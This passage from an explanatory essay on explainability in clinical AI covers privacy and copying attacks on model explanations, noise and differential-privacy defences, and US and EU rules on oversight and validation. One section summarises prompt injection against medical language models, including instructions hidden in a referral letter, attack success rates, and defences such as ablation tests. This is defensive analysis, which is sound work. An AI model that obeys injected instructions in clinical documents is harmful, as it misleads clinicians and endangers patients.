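Adding noise to an explanation makes it less useful to the clinician as well as the attacker. Suppose the sepsis chart shows 30 points for lactate and 20 for heart rate, and the software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to each bar. Heart rate would then appear more important than lactate in about 24% of charts. The attacker could still estimate the patient's lactate as 4.5, give or take 1. That is clearly above the normal limit of about 2, so the noise would barely protect the patient. If the software drew new noise each time, an attacker could also remove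 most of it by requesting the same chart repeatedly and averaging the results.

How well a defence works depends on the attack. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the methods in *DeepLeak* reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. A simple alteration of the explanations did little to prevent copying, changing the stolen model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. When another defence added noise only to the model's probabilities, attacks that used the explanations still ranked training images above outside ones 87% to 89% of the time. A hospital therefore has to test all of the system's displayed outputs together.

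Adding noise during training can give a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient's record can affect the finished model. Explanations calculated only from that model have the same guarantee. The guarantee does not protect the patient being diagnosed, because that patient's record was not in the training data, and it does not prevent attackers from copying the model.

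*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) found that training a network on altered images made its heat maps more stable. The test used handwritten digits, so a hospital cannot assume the same benefit for X-rays.

Checks on the input have had mixed results against prompt injection. Clusmann and colleagues added instructions to behave ethically, which reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other three models. Using a second copy of the model to look for malicious content did not solve the problem either. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) studied defences for medical systems in which several models work together, but it also involved no deployed system or real records.

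Software could also erase all text from an image before the model reads it, but that would remove the L or R that marks the side of an X-ray, which a physician needs before treating a collapsed lung. A more selective check is an ablation test, in which the hospital could run the model with and without the referral letter and warn the physician if the diagnosis changes. This would expose an instruction hidden in the letter, or a model that was just repeating the first doctor's opinion. It would double the computation, and some warnings would be false because letters often contain information that should change a diagnosis.

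### The argument against secrecy

Some of these defences work by showing people less. Security researchers have long objected to relying on secrecy. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should be safe even if an attacker knows how it works. Shokri and colleagues applied this principle in their attacks by assuming that the attacker knew the model's design and how its developers had trained it.

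The evidence on explanations partly supports this objection. Prompt injection succeeded against models whose weights were secret, and hiding explanations does not stop attackers from constructing their own. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding faults. Clusmann and colleagues could not investigate why some models resisted injection better than others, because the developers had not published their training methods. They ask developers to publish these methods. In the emergency physician's case, an outsider who could inspect the classifier might discover its reliance on chest drains before any patient was harmed.

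Secrecy has some value. It made copying up to hundreds of times slower in Milli and colleagues' experiments, and a developer that cannot protect its model may not build one. Openness can also be irreversible, since a hospital can close an account or correct a display but cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which simple, readable models, built to explain a more complex one, sometimes revealed more about the training patients than the original. A developer that wants outsiders to look for faults should therefore test a readable model for such leaks before publishing it.

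## What regulators require, and the case for validation instead

Regulators partly determine how much developers disclose. In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis of its advice. In the European Union, the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to supply information about them and make human oversight possible. Both approaches rely on clinicians to notice errors. Some researchers think regulators should rely on thorough testing instead.

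### When American law treats software as a medical device

The FDA can require a company to show that a medical device is safe and effective before selling it. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set out the four conditions. Software is exempt only if its developer intends it:

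- not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system;
- to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
- to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

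The fourth condition depends on what the developer intends the software to do, not on how often clinicians who review the basis find a mistake.

The emergency physician's system analyses an X-ray, so it fails the first condition and is a device, however good its explanation. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts scans, pathology images and skin photographs as medical images. It also counts pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one. A heat map therefore cannot help a program qualify for the exemption, because any program that needs one has analysed an image.

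The FDA treats a written account of an image differently from the image, because the account counts as medical information. Software that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings may avoid the FDA's device requirements, but it becomes subject to them if it reads the image itself. A language model that read only the referral letter for the physician's patient might therefore avoid those requirements if the decision were not urgent, although it could not check the first doctor's diagnosis.

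### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition narrowly. Exempt software could not give a specific diagnosis or directive, or be intended for time-critical decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The agency was concerned about automation bias. It reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information, and that they have too little time to consider other information in an emergency, as JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, objected that the agency had added conditions with arguably no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS)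 Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. Software may now give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and names only one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

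The FDA no longer considers urgency under the third condition, but it still does under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry cannot properly review the basis for a recommendation. It does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it does intend to regulate one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. A program that sounds an alarm for sepsis or stroke also remains a regulated device.

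Developers will often decide whether only one option is appropriate, because this software does not go through FDA review before sale. A program that wrongly rules out the alternatives would then show only one diagnosis when the clinician most needs to see the others. But the evidence that a list protects clinicians is weak. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis much more often when it headed a ranked list than when it appeared alone.

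To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical validation studies. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown. Faruq and Deoras add that developers should put the most useful information first to avoid overloading clinicians.

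Most of this information describes the system, not the individual answer. A sepsis program could show a physician that it was right for 85% of patients in a study and that her patient's lactate result was missing, without showing which values raised the score. The FDA's idea of a "basis" for a recommendation is therefore closer to a summary of validation than to a faithful explanation. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may try to satisfy the statute another way.

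### The health-records rule and its repeal

A separate federal rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the rule applies to technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify or recommend, whatever the level of risk.

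Since January 2025, certified software that offers such a tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists several, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. Such a summary, usually called a model card, describes the tool in general terms, so it reveals much less to an attacker than a gradient or a patient's record does.

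In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC proposed in December 2025 to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all the model-card requirements. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but keeps the full repeal of the model cards. It also ends the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the old requirements apply until then.

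ONC argued for the repeal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms belonged under FDA oversight and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the repeal. Some replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety.

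ONC may be right about clinicians, but that alone doesn't justify the repeal. The emergency physician doesn't need to know who funded a tool while she decides whether to insert a chest drain. But a hospital committee might learn from a model card that all the training images came from one hospital, and ask how many of the patients with a pneumothorax already had drains. Hospitals can still require this information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, although a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

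Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because the FDA does not review exempt software. Nonalgorithmic writes that only the nondiscrimination rule will now apply to many tools in health records. This slightly overstates the change, since a developer who wants to keep the exemption still has to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. But nobody has to check this before the tool goes on sale.

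### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body. This covers most diagnostic software. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, including prioritising patients for emergency care.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may be unsafe and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe any ability the system has to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could therefore argue that a system with good instructions complies even if it gives no reasons for individual diagnoses.

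Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, detect unexpected performance, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists were more critical of advice labelled as coming from an AI but followed it about as often. Clinicians warned about automation bias could likewise become more sceptical without catching more errors.

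Article 86 lets a patient ask a hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the hospital based the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the patient in a way he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the Act's list of high-risk uses, not systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices. A patient could therefore use it to ask why a triage system made him wait, but generally not why an AI system detected a pneumothorax on his X-ray.

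The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Articles 13 and 14 will apply to the listed uses, such as emergency triage, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The starting date for Article 86 is less clear in practice, because it is in a different chapter but depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to them directly.

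### Whether anyone has to test the clinician

| Rule | What it expects of people | Does it explicitly require a measurement of how often clinicians catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | The clinician reviews the basis and relies on her own judgement | No |
| US health-records rule, before the repeal | Users consult information about the tool | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Users interpret the output appropriately | No |
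| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers detect problems, remain aware of automation bias and override the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The hospital explains the decision afterwards | No |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test that a high-risk system complies with the Act's requirements, including effective human oversight under Article 14. A regulator could therefore ask for evidence that clinicians notice the system's errors. But the Act doesn't prescribe a method for testing this or say what proportion of errors clinicians would have to catch.

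American device regulations come closer for some image software. If a program marks or characterises suspicious areas on medical images, its developer must submit test results showing that it improves readers' performance. None of the rules in the table explicitly requires such a test of clinicians and AI together. But readers can improve on average while catching fewer of the AI's errors. Developers do not need to show an improvement in readers' diagnoses for programs that only move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue.

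Regulators are therefore relying on an assumption that has had little support in experiments. Jabbour and colleagues tested it directly by giving clinicians a biased model with heat maps that showed the bias, and the maps prevented little, if any, of the harm.

Hospitals and agencies could learn more from records of routine use. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a pilot programme in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by clinicians raised the total to 84%, which means the reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Review therefore changed many outcomes, although these figures do not show whether the reviewers were right, and approving payment is a different task from diagnosis. A hospital cannot know how often review changes the outcomes of its own system unless it records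 the AI's answer and the final decision separately.

### The argument for validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that explanations cannot currently justify individual decisions. One reason is that a heat map shows which part of an image the model responded to, but not which feature in that part mattered. The clinician has to guess the feature, and she will tend to assume that the model used the one she would have looked for.

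Explanations can also be wrong, and usually nobody measures how often, so the clinician would need a way to check the explanation before using it to check the diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues do see a use for explanations in development and audits, where people can look for patterns across many cases.

For decisions about patients, Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on rigorous validation, which means testing a system on patients who were not in its training data, including patients from other hospitals. Doctors already use some drugs, such as paracetamol, without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that these drugs are safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues warn against requiring clinical AI to be explainable, since this could reassure people without making the system safer.

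Their argument against explanations is weaker for the readable models Rudin proposes and for evidence the clinician can check herself, such as a lung edge at a stated place on the X-ray.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a model can perform much worse with different scanners or patients, and its developer can update it, whereas a drug's chemical composition stays the same. When Chapagai and colleagues used a network trained at one American hospital on X-rays from Hanoi, more than half of its positive findings were false. These differences support testing models at each hospital and after each update, which is more demanding than a single trial before approval.

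### Failures that an average hides

The most serious objection to relying on validation is that a good average can hide failures in particular groups of patients. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Oakden-Rayner, who supports validation. In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020), she and her colleagues examined a classifier for pneumothorax. It ranked a random image with a pneumothorax above a random image without one 87% of the time. The figure was 94% for patients with a chest drain but only 77% for those without one. The system was therefore worse at finding the disease in untreated patients, who had the most to gain from a diagnosis.

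The researchers found this failure through more detailed validation, by labelling the drains and calculating the results separately. But they first had to suspect that drains mattered. Explanations could help here, for example if an auditor noticed that heat maps often highlighted drains or that nearest neighbours often contained them. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this kind of use, so the two sides disagree less about audits than about what to show the clinician.

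Validating a system separately for smaller and smaller groups soon requires more patients than a hospital has. To be 95% confident that the system is wrong in fewer than 1% of a group, a hospital needs to test it on about 300 patients from that group without finding an error. If one patient in 200 belongs to the group, finding those 300 would take about 60,000 patients. The hospital could never do this for every combination of age, disease, device and scanner, so for an unusual patient, the clinician may be the only remaining check.

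That is a good reason to keep her involved, but it isn't evidence that an explanation will help her. A warning that the validation data included few patients like this one might help her more.

### Whether patients are owed reasons

Another objection is that good results are not enough, because clinicians and patients have a right to reasons. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann et al., 2020) concludes that leaving out explainability threatens core ethical values in medicine. A patient who has to agree to treatment needs to understand why his doctor recommends it, and the doctor remains responsible for a recommendation she may be unable to justify.

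A plausible but unfaithful explanation does not meet this obligation. If the emergency physician tells her patient that the AI detected a lung edge when it responded to the drain, she has given him a false account of the system. She can give him honest reasons for her own decision, such as what she saw on the X-ray and how well he is breathing. She can also tell him that an AI contributed and how often it is wrong. Article 86, where it applies, requires much the same information, and she can provide all of it without describing the model's internal calculations.

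This answer works less well when the physician follows the AI against her own judgement. On the hardest cases, a system like MAI-DxO may be right in about nine out of ten disagreements with a generalist, so following it can be sensible even if she cannot see why it is right. The only honest reason she could give is its record of accuracy. Some patients would accept this, as they accept laboratory tests that neither they nor their doctors can explain in detail.

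However, the record would not help a patient challenge a mistake in his own case. If the laboratory mixed up his blood sample, he needs to know whether the diagnosis depended on it. The hospital could find out by running the system again with the right result, which is a form of ablation test. This would give him a faithful answer about the one fact he disputes, without explaining the rest of the model.

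Ghassemi and colleagues' argument also applies to human review. Regulators do not approve a drug just because it seems reasonable that it will work, and the similar assumption that clinicians will catch a system's mistakes if they can read its reasons needs testing too. A hospital that relies on clinicians to make a system safe would need to test them using it, as well as validate the software. The test would need to include enough wrong diagnoses from the system to measure how many the clinicians catch.
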